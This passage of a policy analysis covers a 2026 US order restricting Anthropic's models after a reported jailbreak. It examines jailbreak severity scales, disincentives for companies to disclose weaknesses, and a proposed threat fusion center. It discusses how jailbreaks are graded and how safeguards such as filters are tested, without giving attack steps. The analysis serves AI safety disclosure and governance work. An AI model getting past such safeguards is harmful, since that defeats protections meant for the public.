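The government approved Mythos 5 for some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the export controls on both models on 30 June. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted them after Anthropic added safeguards. Anthropic had trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards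 and found both extremely strong.

Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that the jailbreak was minor. Moussouris provides some outside support, but she also got the report from Anthropic. The government gives no comparable account in these sources, so it may have had reasons that outsiders cannot assess.

### Whether agreed criteria would have helped

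Anthropic's own conclusion was that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. In July 2026 Anthropic published an early draft of one. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
- For how many different tasks does it work?
- How much effort and skill with AI models does it take to turn the method into an attack?
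- How easily can an attacker find the method?

The total gives a level from CJS-0 to CJS-4, and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the answer to the first question is that the attacker gains nothing, scoring stops at CJS-0. Judges can raise the calculated level if they think it is too low, but they can't lower it.

Based on Anthropic's test results, the June jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere. But Anthropic would be grading its own product on a scale it drafted after the dispute. An official who had seen other evidence might have assigned a different level.

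The scale would still have improved the argument. Whether this was a jailbreak depends partly on how the word is defined, but CAISI could have tested, perhaps within days, whether other public models could do the same thing. The two sides could have settled at least that point before cutting off users, or during a short suspension.

A small disagreement about the first question could change the result a lot. For example, a jailbreak that is easy to use and already public scores highly on the last two questions, but those points count only if judges decide that the attacker gains something. Even a small gain makes them count in full.

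A jailbreak's grade can also change over time, so any grade should include a date. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a notorious software flaw. The example assumes that no other tool could find the flaw in December 2021, so the jailbreak would have been serious then. Today it would score zero because every scanner detects the flaw.

The scale lacks attacker tiers, which would have helped. Uplift depends on the user, so the first question has a clear answer only for a stated attacker. The order sorted people by nationality rather than capability. Under its terms, a foreign engineer at Anthropic lost access, while an American criminal with an ordinary account did not. Export controls work this way, so the order may reflect the legal tool available more than the government's view of the threat. An agreed attacker profile would have made it easier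 to see that the restrictions did not track capability.

Neither tool would have settled what the government should do. Officials and developers would also need a rule that connects grades to actions, such as no recall for CJS-0 and immediate restrictions for CJS-4. They would have to agree on a judge too, a role the developer usually fills now. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave and colleagues complain that laboratories listen to outside researchers but dispute the severity of their findings, set their own timetables for fixes and don't guarantee any action. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers.

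The Frontier Model Forum released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026, with four components scored from 0 to 3. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* points out that these closely resemble Anthropic's four questions, though the site could not confirm that Anthropic helped to write the framework. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak scoring zero may still be harmful, but that ordinary security practices should deal with it. It is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the first version before then. Kumari's *Explained* notes that the framework is about getting past cybersecurity safeguards, so it would not settle a similar dispute about biology.

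### Why companies and states hold back

Competition law makes rivals cautious about talking to each other. According to InfoCom, lawyers have warned that US authorities could treat coordination between the largest laboratories as an illegal restriction of output. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested an exemption for safety work, while Lehane thinks none is needed. The warning seems much more relevant to an agreement to delay models than to a shared threat model describing ten hackers with $1 million, which doesn't restrict output. But Meserole told Congress that companies need clearer guidance on what competition and export-control law lets them share. Until that guidance exists, a cautious lawyer may block even a harmless document.

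A company that reports a weakness may also suffer for it. The Forum's 2026 brief warns that companies will share less if sharing exposes them to penalties, lawsuits or new reporting duties. Meserole adds that companies don't know when the government might have to release what they tell it.

The June order gave them a concrete reason to worry. Suppose a company would lose $20 million a day if the government withdrew its model. A 19-day withdrawal, about as long as Fable 5's, would cost it $380 million. If each voluntary report has a 1% chance of causing such a withdrawal, its expected cost is $3.8 million, which gives the company a strong reason not to report anything that looks minor. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, quoted by Ma, similarly predicted that laboratories might become less willing to discuss weaknesses with officials.

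A rule that set out in advance which severity levels could lead to restrictions would remove much of the uncertainty for companies that report voluntarily, and the government could still act in an emergency. A complete promise not to use voluntary reports against the companies that made them would go too far, because a government that learns of an imminent catastrophe has to act.

Companies don't want to reveal how their models work, so the Forum has built legal and technical protections for intellectual property into its channel. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, which is outside the channel, argued that calls for stricter safety could let the leading laboratories write the rules and keep their lead. The Forum says it plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. If a private channel produced a common set of attacker tiers, publishing it would partly address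 Gomez's concern, because smaller companies could use and criticise the tiers.

Distrust between states is harder to remedy. Meserole reports that groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have used advanced AI in cyberattacks, and the strongest tiers in any threat model describe states like these. A government will not tell a rival which of the rival's operations it has detected. Sharing between allies can be difficult too. The June order covered every foreign national, which as worded would include British staff at AISI, even though AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards a few weeks earlier. A generic profile is easier to share across borders than the AI model it is meant to test, because it contains no intelligence or technology.

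### The proposal for a fusion center

Much of what governments know about people seeking biological, chemical or nuclear weapons is classified, so developers have to guess at it. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center where US officials and frontier companies would combine what they know. Intelligence agencies would give cleared company staff information about real attackers. The companies would use it to design filters and test models, and would report suspicious user behaviour in return.

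Hersman argues that no existing body has the combination of legal authority, secure computers and highly cleared staff needed to share sensitive threat models. CAISI and the Frontier Model Forum rely on voluntary sharing and unclassified tests, and the centres through which industries share security warnings deal mainly with cyber incidents. She sees the biggest gap in biology. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so companies can learn from public cases, but attempts to build biological weapons are rare and the evidence about them is sensitive.

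Hersman's proposal is one of several related ones. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has called for a single federal point for information on AI risks, and CSET has argued for sharing intelligence with developers. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave agencies 120 days to build partnerships for joint red-teaming and sharing threat intelligence, but Hersman considers the White House's approach too focused on cyber threats and too improvised.

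Six weeks earlier, Meserole had argued against creating entirely new channels, telling Congress that strengthening existing ones would be faster and more effective because the people involved already trust each other. He runs one of the channels that would benefit. He also warned that important signals can get lost among too many routine reports.

His argument is strongest for cyber threats, where companies, CAISI and the industry centres already share a lot of information. It is weaker for biological threats, because even trusted people need clearance to discuss classified material. The government might be able to add cleared staff and secure systems to CAISI instead of founding a new body. Hersman argues for the function, and which organization performs it matters less.

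The June order complicates either version. Hersman treats the damage to trust as a reason to build more ties between companies and government, but a company may hesitate to send its worst findings to a government that recently ordered its best models offline in a letter that gave no details. Reports about users also raise privacy concerns. Hersman calls for strong civil-liberties protections, which would have to specify how suspicious a conversation must be before a company passes it to an intelligence agency.

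A classified center could also make tests harder to compare. If five cleared American companies tested their models against a secret profile, smaller developers, foreign laboratories and the public would not know what the results meant. Using Sandia's 2007 method, cleared analysts at the center could avoid this by releasing only the published tier that a real group matches. A company without clearance would then know to prepare for, say, a P3 attacker with six months.
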